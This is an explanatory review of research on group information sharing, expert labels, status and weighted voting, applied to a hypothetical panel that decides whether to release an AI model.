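*Information Sharing and Team Performance*, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, analysed 72 studies with 4,795 groups. Teams that shared more information performed better (correlation 0.42), and the relationship was stronger for sharing facts that others didn't know (0.50) than for communicating openly in general (0.32). In hidden-profile tasks, groups spent much more of their discussion on shared facts than on unshared ones. The correlation for this bias was 0.69, which the paper converts to a gap of 1.38 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual standards.

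Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) covered 65 hidden-profile studies and 3,189 groups and, as Nicholson and colleagues report, compared two measures of discussion. Information coverage, which is how much of the available unshared information the group mentions, had a correlation of 0.56 with decision quality. Discussion focus, which is how much of the group's talk is about unshared information, had a correlation of only 0.25. A panel that mentioned all five reasons to delay but spent most of its meeting on the summary would score well on coverage and badly on focus, and the results suggest that it would have a decent chance of deciding correctly. A chair should therefore worry less about repetition than about whether any private fact has yet to come up.

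A third meta-analysis, of 45 effects from 20 publications, also found that groups favoured shared information, but by less than expected. The bias was smaller when groups chose among few options and when they had less than 30 minutes. It was also smaller in hidden-profile tasks than in tasks where the options were equally attractive.

That last result makes the disagreement harder to explain. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch based their large estimate only on hidden-profile tasks, so on this evidence it should have been one of the smaller estimates. A more likely explanation is that the reviews selected different experiments and measured the bias differently. Results also vary widely within each review. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch estimated that the true correlation for the bias lies anywhere between 0.39 and 0.98 in most settings, so a single average is a poor guide to any particular panel.

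A release decision usually involves few options, which should reduce the bias. But nobody can prove on the day that release is right or wrong, and Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found a stronger bias on such questions of judgement (0.86) than on questions with a demonstrable answer (0.62). The higher figure comes from only four results.

The correlations between sharing and performance don't prove that sharing causes better decisions, since a group with more capable members might both share more and decide better. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that teams shared more when more of their members could have reached the right answer alone. Teams of similar people also shared somewhat more than mixed ones. This is a problem for oversight panels, because companies choose members from different specialisms so that they will know different things.

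### Forgetting and pay

Stasser and Titus took away the students' notes before the discussion, which few real panels would do. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes argue in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* that much of the apparent failure to share information is a failure of memory. They also thought that earlier participants might have disagreed about what made a good candidate. So they replaced the descriptions with plain ratings, paid each student $1 for every positive rating of the candidate their group chose, and deducted 50 cents for every negative one.

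The payments made preferences more uniform but didn't improve the decisions. Working from memory, groups of four chose the best candidate in 2 of 18 cases, which is worse than guessing. When they could keep their sheets, they chose correctly in all 12 cases. All these results came from the same 24 students, who always used the sheets in the last two rounds, so practice may have helped a little, but it could hardly explain so large a difference.

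The sampling formula shows why memory mattered so much. If p is now the chance that a student remembers a given fact and everyone reports all they remember, the best candidate comes out ahead on average only if:

10p > 6[1 − (1 − p)⁴]

The left side is the expected dollar value of the private facts, which favour the best candidate. The right side is the expected dollar value of the shared facts, which favour the rival and which any of four people might remember. The condition holds only if p is above 0.58, but the students remembered about 33%.

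The researchers then cut the number of attributes per candidate from 16 to 7. Students now recalled 85% of their facts correctly, and groups that pooled everything without error should have succeeded 78% of the time. They succeeded in 14 of 40 cases (35%), which was still a large improvement on the 5% of members' own first choices that were correct.

Much of the shortfall came from students misremembering facts. When someone misremembered a shared fact, the group corrected it 88% of the time. Nobody could correct a mistake about a private fact, because nobody else had seen it. Lightle and colleagues estimated that groups would have succeeded 67% of the time if they had corrected mistakes about private facts at the same rate. The tendency to forget facts that count against one's favourite explained much less of the shortfall, at most 5.5 percentage points. The need to sort out conflicting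 memories may also be one reason groups talk so much about what they all know.

This is a serious objection to reading every failed hidden profile as evidence that people withhold information or ignore each other, but it doesn't rule out biased judgement. In Faulmüller and colleagues' second experiment, participants received all the facts on paper and could take as long as they liked, yet three quarters of those with a misleading first preference still chose wrongly. The materials may explain the difference. Lightle and colleagues gave every rating a fixed cash value, so a group with the sheets in front of it only had to add them up. People could disagree about how much each quality of the applicants for the professorship mattered, as they could about the facts on a new model. A release panel with perfect notes could therefore still discount the failed test.

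Good notes still help. Voigtlaender, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2009), in *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, found that people were more likely to identify the best option when they listed and organised all the information about each one. Lightle and colleagues recommend duplicating some work, so that a second person can catch mistakes in information that only one person would otherwise have. If p is 0.3 and two members of the release panel read the results by language instead of one, the chance that at least one of them mentions the failed test rises from 30% to 51%. The second reader could also confirm that the test failed.

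### Do real panels face hidden profiles?

The experimenters designed these tasks so that the private facts would point to a different decision than the shared ones. When private facts point the same way as the summary, a panel can neglect them and still decide correctly. Laboratory results therefore show how groups cope with hidden profiles, but not how often real groups encounter one. A safety summary that reports only averages can hide a failure in one language or, just as easily, hide that a worrying average comes from a single faulty test.

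Most participants have been students, but experienced decision-makers don't seem to do much better. *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021) gave a hidden profile to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, in 47 groups of three. Each group had to choose a manager from three candidates, using criteria drawn from the members' own profession. Only a fifth of the groups chose the best candidate. The initial majority preference strongly influenced the choice, and two structured discussion procedures did not improve it. The board members were still satisfied with how they had decided, so a panel's own confidence is a poor sign that it has heard all the relevant information.

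Those groups were formed at random, and many of their members had probably never worked together, which may matter. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify a suspect from a set of clues. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups with at least two members who knew each other did best when some clues were private. The strangers tended to add up their opinions, while the acquaintances pooled their information. A standing review board might therefore handle private information better than most laboratory groups, provided its members don't also defer to each other more.

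Real panels can also check facts in ways that experimenters rule out. A board can adjourn, ask for the raw results and call in whoever ran the test, whereas Lightle and colleagues gave their groups five minutes and no way to check a private fact. But the board will do this only if someone has mentioned the fact and the others think it worth checking. Telling members who is an expert in what can help get the fact mentioned, and a colleague who openly prefers delay can help both to get it mentioned and to convince the others that it is worth checking.

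A panel could find out with little effort how often its discussions miss facts that only some members know. Before each meeting, members would write down any relevant facts they know that the summary omits. Someone outside the panel could later compare these lists with the minutes to see which facts never came up and whether they would have changed the decision.

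## What labelling members as experts does to information sharing

A fact that only one panel member knows is more likely to come up if the others know whom to ask. The junior member on the release panel might say nothing about the failed test for a whole meeting, but staying silent would be harder if the chair had opened by saying that the junior member was the one who had read the results for each language. Several experiments have found that labelling members by what they know helps groups share information. Labels that show rank have worked less well, though high-status members don't simply drown out everyone else.

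### Telling the group who knows what

Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, asked people to read a murder mystery and then meet in groups of three to agree on the guilty suspect. Each group had all the clues between them, but each member's version left out some that were needed to identify the culprit. The experimenters told some groups which member had extra information about each suspect. These groups mentioned more of the unshared clues and were more likely to name the right person.

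Warning individual members that they would receive more information about a particular suspect had no such benefit. Stasser and colleagues concluded that members must all recognise who is responsible for which subject. If everyone knows who has the clues about the gardener, the others know whom to ask and that person can expect their questions. A private email telling the junior member to look after the results for each language would therefore be a poor substitute for an announcement to the whole panel.

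Telling most members who the expert is may be enough to improve information sharing. In *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?* (2013), Baumann and Bonner describe an experiment in which groups made a decision about a fictional company. One member of each group had more information than the rest, and the researchers varied how many members knew this beforehand. Groups discussed unique information much more thoroughly when a majority knew who the expert was than when half or fewer did. On a five-member panel, that would mean telling at least three people.

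The results for how much weight groups gave to unique information were less clear. Baumann and Bonner thought the weighting improved in two steps, first when one member knew who the expert was and again when a majority did. The abstract of their paper, *Member Awareness of Expertise, Information Sharing, Information Weighting, and Group Decision Making*, is more cautious. Several patterns fitted the statistical estimates of weighting, but only the majority pattern fitted members' own reports of it. Members' ratings of each other's expertise fitted none of the patterns tested, so a group may use an expert's facts better without consciously rating that person more highly.

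People also need to remember the labels. Garnier, Mattatia and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of named caps on anesthesia and intensive care team performance*, note that surgical teams introduce themselves before an operation, but earlier studies found staff could recall only about 30% of their colleagues' identities. They randomly assigned 32 simulated emergencies at a French hospital to be done with or without caps showing each person's name and profession. Instructors scored team performance at an average of 37 out of 44 with the caps and 33 without them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.6 to 7.9 points, so the true benefit could be anywhere from trivial to large.

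The instructors didn't know the purpose of the trial, but they could presumably see the caps. They scored teamwork in general and didn't count how many private facts came up. The trial supports keeping labels in view during a meeting, for instance on name cards. But a cap that reads "nurse" shows colleagues both the wearer's skills and the wearer's rank in the hospital, and the trial can't show which of these helped.

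A label could also be useful after the meeting. Stewart and Stasser found in 1995 that when groups write up their discussions, they are more likely to include facts that were widely known beforehand than facts that only one member knew. The member labelled as the expert on a subject would be a sensible person to check the minutes on it.

### When labelled experts compete

Labels can also reduce sharing, even when they describe only what someone has read. In an experiment with 47 groups, researchers gave some groups cooperative goals and others competitive ones. They told half the groups of each kind which member knew most about each option. The table shows how much of the unshared information the groups mentioned.

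| Goals | Without expert labels | With expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 83% | 93% |
| Competitive | 63% | 45% |

The drop among competitive groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). But labelled experts in those groups also repeated unshared facts less often, and that difference was statistically significant.

Labels seem to have changed how competent members thought their colleagues were. When everyone had a label, people in the cooperative groups rated their colleagues as more competent, while people in the competitive groups rated theirs as less competent. In the competitive groups, members who rated themselves further above their colleagues also shared less information. One explanation is that competitive people see a label as an advantage over their colleagues and want to protect it.

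The labels made no detectable difference to whether groups chose correctly. This may be because 91% of the cooperative groups and only 4% of the competitive groups succeeded, which left little room for the labels to change the result. Labelling sped up the cooperative groups, which took about 95 seconds instead of 133, but slowed the competitive groups, which took 193 seconds instead of 114.

An oversight panel can easily be competitive without anyone intending it. For example, red-team testers may earn individual bounties, and two safety teams at the same company may both want credit for catching a flaw. Announcing who specialises in what could make competing members guard their findings. A company that wants to use expert labels should probably first look at what it rewards.

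### Rank in medical teams and mixed-status groups

Hospitals are a good place to study rank, because everyone in a clinical team knows who is senior. Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000), in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, formed 24 teams, each with a resident (a doctor in specialist training), an intern and a third-year medical student. Each member watched a different version of a filmed interview with an actor playing a patient, and the team then met to diagnose the patient. Some facts appeared in all three versions and others in only one. The teams mentioned the shared facts more often, and they gave more wrong diagnoses when the case was a hidden profile, meaning that the correct diagnosis depended on facts that only one member had seen.

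Rank may not have caused those errors. The experiment had no teams of equals for comparison, and groups of students with no hierarchy also fail hidden profile tasks. The experiment does show that medical training and a clear chain of seniority were not enough to prevent the errors.

In an earlier study of three-person teams of physicians, *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) found that leaders repeated much more case information than other members did, and that they repeated unshared information at a steadily increasing rate as the discussion went on. The researchers took this as evidence that leaders manage the group's information. A second study of such teams, with the same main title (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998), found that leaders also asked more questions.

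A leader who repeats a private fact keeps it in the discussion when it might otherwise have disappeared after one mention. On the release panel, the chair could do this by asking what went wrong in the failed test and returning to the answer later. In the 1998 study, teams made more accurate diagnoses when they pooled more unshared information, but repeating facts affected only the bias in their diagnoses, not the accuracy. A chair who keeps returning to one fact could therefore sway the panel without making it more likely to be right.

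Hollingshead (1996), in *Information Suppression and Status Persistence in Group Decision-Making*, gives the most direct evidence that status differences can reduce how much information a group shares. She compared three-person groups of equals with groups of mixed status. Only the low-status member of each mixed group received the information needed to make the best decision, while in the equal groups a randomly chosen member received it. The mixed-status groups made worse decisions and referred to that information less often.

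This is very close to the junior member's position on the release panel. But a count of references doesn't show whether the low-status members spoke up less or their colleagues didn't take up what they said. The study also always gave the critical information to the low-status member, which is the worst case for a mixed-status group. If the most senior person had held it, the same hierarchy might have done less damage or even helped.

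Hollingshead also tested whether communicating by computer would solve the problem. It didn't, and it also suppressed information exchange. Weisband, Schneider and Connolly (1995), in *Computer-Mediated Communication and Social Information*, likewise found in three experiments that status differences persisted face to face and electronically. They suggest that status labels, and the impressions people form from them, affect participation and influence more than the medium does.

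Bhappu, Griffith and Northcraft (1997), in *Media effects and communication bias in diverse groups*, got a different result with 17 groups, each of three men and three women. Social group membership biased attention and influence in face-to-face discussion, but the bias disappeared in electronic discussion, even when the system identified participants. The most likely reason for the difference is that these groups discussed a controversial topic on which nobody was labelled as better qualified. A panel that moves its meeting to a chat channel but keeps labels such as "principal scientist" beside messages is closer to the experiments of Weisband and colleagues.

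### Why junior members stick to the summary

Low-ranking members have their own reason to talk about what everyone already knows. Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman's *Mutual Enhancement* reports three experiments in which people rated each other more favourably for mentioning shared information. The effect was related to partners exchanging the same facts, but not to how much participants liked their partners or whether they thought they had similar opinions.

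Wittenbaum and Park's review, *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, uses this finding to explain why status changes what people say. Leaders, experts and others whom the group already considers capable don't need to improve their image, so they can risk mentioning facts that nobody else can confirm. Lower-status members gain respect by mentioning shared facts, and may then risk an unshared one later in the discussion. *Member Status and Information Exchange in Decision-Making Groups* (Wittenbaum and Bowman, 2005) explores whether status also helps explain why groups favour shared information.

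If this account is right, the junior member might spend the first half of the meeting agreeing that the model passed overall and mention the failed test only towards the end. A chair who ended the meeting early would never hear about the test. The review therefore recommends allowing plenty of time, as well as appointing a leader and telling members about their expert roles.

The advice about time has the weakest support of these. One of the meta-analyses described earlier found less bias towards shared information in groups that had under 30 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that private facts need a long discussion to emerge. Longer meetings may give people more chances to repeat the summary. Telling the panel at the start what the junior member has read might give that member some of the missing standing without the wait, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

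### Do experts silence other people?

Thomas-Hunt, Ogden and Neale (2003), in *Who's Really Sharing?*, studied groups whose members had different functional backgrounds. Members whom the group saw as experts were more likely than non-experts to emphasise both what everyone knew and the unique knowledge that other members had contributed. They did not emphasise their own unique knowledge more than non-experts did.

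*The Impact of Experts on Information Sharing During Group Discussion* (Franz and Larson, 2002) seems at first to contradict this. The study compared groups with an identified expert, groups with an unidentified expert and groups with no expert. Experts contributed more information, especially when they were identified, but there was no sign that their presence led the other members to contribute more.

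The two sets of results on other members' knowledge are compatible if they concern different stages of a discussion. Thomas-Hunt and colleagues studied what experts did with facts that someone else had already raised, while Franz and Larson studied whether non-experts raised more facts. On the release panel, the expert might readily take up the failed test once the junior member had mentioned it, but do nothing to encourage the junior member to mention it.

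Findings differ on whether experts share more of what they alone know. Franz and Larson's results and Wittenbaum and Park's review suggest that they do, while Thomas-Hunt and colleagues found no increase. Differences in what was measured may explain some of this disagreement. Franz and Larson's experts contributed more even when nobody had identified them as experts, so part of the effect can't have come from the label. Thomas-Hunt and colleagues studied perceived expertise, which a person can have without any extra knowledge.

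Neither study gives much support to the claim that an expert's presence silences a panel. But an expert may emphasise a colleague's fact to dismiss it, and non-experts could say just as much as before and still see their objections fail. The evidence from status theory, in which lower-status people gave up their answers more often, concerns what happens after people state their views.

Thomas-Hunt and colleagues also found that isolated members, who had no ties to the rest of the group, took part in the discussion more than socially connected members did and placed more emphasis on their unique knowledge. Contributing unique knowledge improved the group's opinion of an isolated member but lowered its opinion of a connected one.

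The connected members paid more attention to the isolated member's unique knowledge than to that of the person they were connected to, but they gave better evaluations to people they had closer ties with.

This may be because people expect an outsider to know different things, whereas a friend who brings up an awkward fact seems disloyal. If so, an external reviewer with no friends on a safety board could be well placed to raise a minority concern. A junior member from the expert's own team would also risk more by raising one than a junior member from another department. However, isolation in this study meant a lack of social ties, and an isolated newcomer with a low rank might fare worse.

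Standing also affects who gets help. In a study co-authored by Bunderson and reported by Newswise, group members felt more committed to colleagues they saw as more expert and were more likely to help them, so help tended to go to people higher in the hierarchy. This was especially true of members who were themselves seen as expert. A principal scientist might therefore find several volunteers to check a chart before the meeting, while the junior member tries to interpret the failed test alone.

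As remedies, Bunderson suggests shared goals, shared rewards, work that makes members depend on each other, and keeping teams together for longer. One would also try shared goals and shared rewards to stop labelled experts from competing.

### What a member knows and how good a member is

Many of these results make sense if we distinguish two kinds of expert label. A domain label describes what a member knows or has done, such as "tested the model in Hindi". A rank label indicates how good or senior a member is, such as "principal scientist". The invented release panel could introduce its members with either kind of label.

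| Member | Rank label | Domain label |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Principal scientist | Ran the filter tests |
| Staff member A | Senior product manager | Managed the previous model's launch |
| Staff member B | Senior engineer | Organises the incident team |
| Staff member C | Senior account manager | Works with the largest customers |
| Junior member | Research assistant | Read the results by language |

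Each domain label points to the reason to delay that only the labelled member knows, while the rank labels point to the expert, who knows just one of the five reasons.

There is decent evidence that domain labels help cooperative groups. The labels in the murder mystery described what information each person had, not how good a detective they were. If labels like these doubled each private fact's chance of coming up from 30% to 60%, the release panel would hear an average of three reasons to delay instead of 1.5. The experiments don't establish that the effect would be this large on a real panel.

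There is also decent evidence, including Hollingshead's experiment, that status differences can hurt when the least senior person holds the critical information. But the idea that a panel would do better by replacing rank labels with domain labels is an inference from separate experiments, none of which compared the two kinds of label on the same task. The experiments also differed in other ways. In the murder mystery, the labels identified people with important clues, while in Hollingshead's mixed-status groups the low-status member had the critical information. Perhaps any label helps when it identifies the person who has the important information.

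*The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison, although it concerns posts on X rather than group discussion. Its online experiment varied whether the person posting had "Dr." or "MD" in their username, and whether their profile showed a relevant medical background. Compared with no title, either title changed how credible people found the sender, and the two had about the same effect. Whether the profile information was relevant made no significant difference.

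The result is a warning for panels that plan to add domain labels and keep the titles, because members may notice the title and pay little attention to the rest. But the participants were judging strangers' posts and didn't need to find out who held a missing fact, which is the main purpose of a domain label. A title in a username may also be more noticeable than a line in a profile.

A label that describes what an expert has done can also raise the expert's status. "Ran the filter tests", for example, suggests that the expert is good at testing. In status theory, this would count as a specific status characteristic and add to the expert's influence on related questions. Giving every member a domain label should soften this effect, since everyone then has some claim to be heard, whereas labelling only the most impressive member in effect gives that person a higher rank.

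Simulated panels are unlikely to offer a quick way to learn how expert labels affect human panels. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) labelled one AI agent in each group of three as the instructor, though all three had the same task information, and gave the groups a reasoning problem. The instructors did not simply dominate, and groups whose instructor began with the correct answer often failed to keep it. Barkett's pair of language models, by contrast, deferred to a senior label much as people do. Because these results are inconsistent, a company can't assume that a label that works on AI agents will work on its staff.

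Someone also has to find out who knows what before assigning domain labels. The experimenters knew because they had handed out the clues, but the release panel's chair may not know that the junior member opened the file with the results by language. Baumann and Bonner note that groups typically aren't very good at identifying their experts. A simple remedy is to divide the reading beforehand and announce who is responsible for each part, so that labels are based on assignments rather than guesses about ability.

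Members labelled as experts may leave each subject to the person assigned to it, and then nobody catches that person's mistakes. A member responsible for filters may also feel less entitled to raise a concern about languages. Having more than one member read some of the material, as Lightle and colleagues advise, would reduce the first problem, and the chair could address the second by asking everyone for concerns outside their own area.

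Accurate labels can also draw attention to a mismatch between who knows most and who decides. *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (2024) found that when members knew decision power did not match performance, they thought the arrangement less fair and expected the group to be less successful. Hiding the mismatch would avoid these reactions but leave the panel unable to identify its best-informed member. It may be better to separate the roles openly. The National Communication Association's *Why Can’t Groups Focus on New Information?* (2009) describes research suggesting that groups may focus more on unique information when some members act as advisers and others as decision-makers. On the release panel, the junior member could then advise on the results by language without having to outrank anyone.

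## How well credentials predict accuracy and how much weight experts should get

A panel that knows whom to ask about each subject must still decide how much weight to give the answer. It could defer to its expert, count every vote equally, or give the expert's vote some extra weight. The best choice depends on how much more accurate the expert is than the other members, and a title may be a poor guide to that.

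### The case for deference

No member of a release panel can check every claim, so a junior member who defers to someone with a better record will usually make fewer mistakes. *Status cues and expertise assessment in groups* (Bunderson and Barton) cites several studies in which groups performed better when members could identify their more expert colleagues and deferred to them. Experience can also produce real skill. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of weather forecasters, who improve with experience and find out within days whether they were right.

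Groups can also defer too little to experts. Gardner (2008), in *Expertise utilization in project teams*, surveyed 104 accounting and consulting teams and found that they did not automatically defer to their experts, even when they had correctly identified them.

### Weighing votes by accuracy

Suppose a panel faces a question with two possible answers, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. Both answers are equally likely beforehand, both mistakes are equally bad, and the members reach their views independently. If a member is right with probability p, the best weight for that member's vote is:

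w = ln(p/(1 − p))

Each member's weight is the logarithm of the odds that the member is right, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the member is right. The panel adds up the weights on each side and chooses the side with the larger total. *Group Decisions Based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2020) explains that the odds from independent judgements multiply, and logarithms turn that multiplication into a sum. A member who does no better than a coin toss gets a weight of zero. Unlike the expectation advantage in status theory, these weights depend on how well a member actually performs.

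Say the expert on the five-member panel is right 80% of the time and the other four members 65% of the time. The expert's weight is 1.39 and each colleague's is 0.62, so the expert's vote is worth about 2.2 ordinary votes. The expert and one colleague can outvote the other three (2.01 to 1.86), but four colleagues together can outvote the expert (2.48 to 1.39). In practice, the panel follows the expert unless everyone else disagrees. Its chance of being right is:

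0.8 × (1 − 0.35⁴) + 0.2 × 0.65⁴ = 0.824

The first part covers cases where the expert is right and at least one colleague agrees. The rest covers cases where the expert is wrong and all four colleagues are right. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones and shows what happens if the credential is misleading and the expert is no more accurate than anyone else.

| Rule | Expert right 80% of the time | Expert right only 65% of the time |
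|---|---|---|
| Follow the expert | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| Simple majority | 81.1% | 76.5% |
| Weighted vote, assuming the expert is right 80% of the time | 82.4% | 70.3% |

Even when the expert deserves the title, a simple majority is slightly more accurate than deferring to the expert. Giving the expert's vote more weight raises the majority's accuracy by just over one percentage point, but lowers it by about six if the credential is misleading. The extra weight improves on a simple majority only if the expert is right more than about 77.5% of the time. The expert should be able to overrule all four colleagues only if he or she is right more than 92% of the time.

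The panel's decision should also depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is ten times as bad as delaying a safe one, the panel should release only when the odds of safety are better than 10 to 1. When the expert and three colleagues favour release and one member objects, the odds are about 14 to 1, so the panel should release. If two members object, the odds fall to 4 to 1, and the panel should delay even though a majority, including the expert, favours release.

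Meyen and colleagues tested how real groups weigh votes. Seven groups of three students watched sequences of red and blue disks and judged whether a fair or a biased coin had produced them. Each member saw a different sequence, gave a private answer with a confidence rating, and then discussed it with the others. The groups were about as accurate as a simulated vote weighted by confidence and more accurate than a simulated simple majority, but they treated votes more equally than the formula recommends. People judge their own confidence well in this task, but a release panel can't assume its members will.

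### Independence and private facts

Majority voting works because members make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. Meyen and colleagues describe radiologists diagnosing from the same X-ray. A poor image could mislead all of them, and in the worst case their combined opinions contain no more information than one.

The four ordinary members of the release panel may be in this position if they have all read the same summary. In the extreme case they always give the same answer, as they also would if three of them copied whichever member spoke first. Both a simple majority and a weighted vote would then follow them and be right only 65% of the time, while following the expert would be right 80% of the time.

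Unshared facts cause a different problem, because a vote shows a member's conclusion but not the reasons for it. In the hidden profile described earlier, all five members may vote for release. No set of positive weights can turn those votes into a decision to delay, even if the weights perfectly reflect each member's usual accuracy. The panel has to hear the private facts before the final vote, although discussing them will make the votes less independent.

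### Do credentials track accuracy?

Burgman and colleagues tested this with 123 experts in health, biosecurity and ecology at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. Participants briefly introduced themselves, then privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on factual questions from their field. They then answered five to ten questions and saw each other's estimates. Most discussed the differences, and then everyone answered again.

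Workshop participants agreed closely on who the experts were. Their self-ratings correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at 0.68 to 0.94, even where they had little information beyond a one-minute introduction. People with more years of experience also received higher ratings in every workshop. But the ratings predicted accuracy poorly. Burgman and colleagues calculated 12 correlations between ratings and errors, one before and one after the discussion in each workshop, and none was statistically significant.

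Status may still have some value as a guide. Nine of the 12 correlations were negative, meaning that higher-rated people tended to make smaller errors, and the average was about −0.19. With at most 25 people and ten questions per workshop, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship. The results suggest that prestige is a weak way to find the most accurate person among those already qualified to sit on a panel. They don't show that experts are no better than lay people, because the organisers chose participants for their relevant experience and training.

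In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast the effects of 15 treatments meant to make people work harder at a task. Citations, academic rank, field and experience with the setting did not correlate with accuracy. The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. As a group, experts predicted the effects more accurately than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments.

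One reason credentials don't reliably predict accuracy may be that judging an uncertain question takes several skills. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) distinguish knowing a subject from being able to adapt that knowledge to new circumstances and express it in probabilities. A doctorate is mainly evidence of knowledge. Feedback probably matters too. A red-team tester learns within seconds whether an attack worked, but a review board may never learn whether a model it delayed would have caused harm. So experience is probably a better guide to how well someone attacks models than to how well they make release decisions.

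Experience can also make people more cautious. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, people with more experience identifying bumblebees gave fewer wrong answers, but they said "don't know" more often and showed no sign of giving more correct answers. A panel that allows only yes or no votes would lose that caution.

Some cues are still better than others. Bunderson (2003), in *Recognizing and utilizing expertise in work groups*, argues that groups infer expertise from both task-related cues and social categories, and that the influence of each depends on the type of group. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Work groups perform best when expertise is judged from task-relevant cues* (2004), the study found that groups performed better when they relied on cues such as education and experience instead of race and gender. This is compatible with Burgman's results,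 because education can be a much better guide than race without being good enough to pick the most accurate of 20 specialists.

Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, found a clearer difference between senior and junior participants. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts answer written questions separately, by adding answers from an AI model. Six senior experts and eight less experienced practitioners rated 159 items about strength and mixed training and gave a reason for each rating. The less experienced group's ratings agreed in direction with the seniors' 65% of the time, but only 38% of their reasons followed similar logic. Over half of the less experienced group's responses contained vague remarks such as "depends on the person".

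This study measured agreement with senior people, not accuracy. A junior participant who was right when all six seniors were wrong would have counted against the junior group. But some faults didn't depend on the seniors being right, such as when some junior participants endorsed a statement and then gave a reason that contradicted it. Junior panel members may well explain themselves worse on average, so a chair should ask to see the evidence before dismissing a badly explained concern.

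### Weighting experts by test results

Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the most accurate people is to test them. Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, turns test results into weights. Analysts have used it on questions about nuclear safety, volcanoes and food-borne disease. It works as follows:

1. Besides the questions the panel needs answered, the analyst asks calibration questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst knows them or will learn them later.
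2. For each question, experts usually give a low, a middle and a high figure. They should believe that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one.
3. The analyst checks whether the true answers fall between these figures about as often as they should. The result is a score for statistical accuracy.
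4. The analyst also scores informativeness, which is higher for experts who give narrower ranges.
5. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight.
6. The analyst averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, describe a calibration question in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, but the average of the experts' median estimates was 533. When the analysts instead combined the experts' full distributions, the median of the combined distribution was close to 200, whether or not they weighted the experts by performance.

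Across 49 studies, about three quarters of the 530 experts failed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level. Cooke and colleagues also checked whether the differences between experts were due to luck by randomly swapping answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average accuracy would exceed that of the typical scrambled panel in about half the studies. It did in 42 of the 49. They still estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

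### Does performance weighting hold up?

Weights that work well on the calibration questions may not work well on the questions a panel cares about, and the answers to those questions rarely become known. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis.

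They beat equal weights by giving narrower ranges, but their average score for statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54. This may be a bad trade-off for a safety panel, because a wide range can accurately reflect that nobody knows the answer.

Much of the benefit also comes from asking experts for ranges rather than single figures. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' middle figures gave errors about 1.65 times as large as those of the best-performing version of the full method. Combining their full distributions with equal weights gave errors only about 1.13 times as large.

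Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, questioned whether the method encourages honest answers and whether it works on new questions. Clemen tested it by leaving out one calibration question at a time. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke object that this kind of test is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and a coin lands heads on half its tosses. The experts deserve equal weight, so their combined forecast for tails is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one toss that landed tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined forecast of tails for the missing toss falls to 32%.

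The objection seems sound, but Cooke devised the method and co-wrote both of the larger validations. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) provides some indirect support from a rival method. Across 45 studies, the rival method almost certainly beat equal weights, but the probability that it beat Cooke's was only 66%.

Individual weights can be very unstable. In one study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions. Across all possible sets of 13 of those questions, only eight experts ever received any weight, and for seven of them, it ranged from zero to 100% depending on the set.

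Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that the accuracy test treats calibration questions as independent, even though one surprising event may affect several answers. In simulations, the test rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Some experts who failed may therefore have been better calibrated than their scores suggest.

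### Test questions for AI safety

A company could write calibration questions from results that panel members haven't seen. Burgman and colleagues suggest using unpublished data, earlier case studies and hypothetical cases, and advise that the questions should resemble the decision at hand. For a release panel, they might include:

- Out of 500 attempts to get weapons advice from the previous model in Hindi, how many succeeded?
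- How many serious flaws did an outside red team find in that model in two weeks?
- Which of these 20 answers did chemists later confirm to be dangerous?

The questions should cover different models, languages and risks. If they all concern one model that turned out to be unusually easy to attack, they test little more than a single guess. By Calleo's calculation, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 in the underlying model, even a very large set is worth at most about 15 independent questions. Separate scores for each subject would also help, since someone who understands filters may know little about languages.

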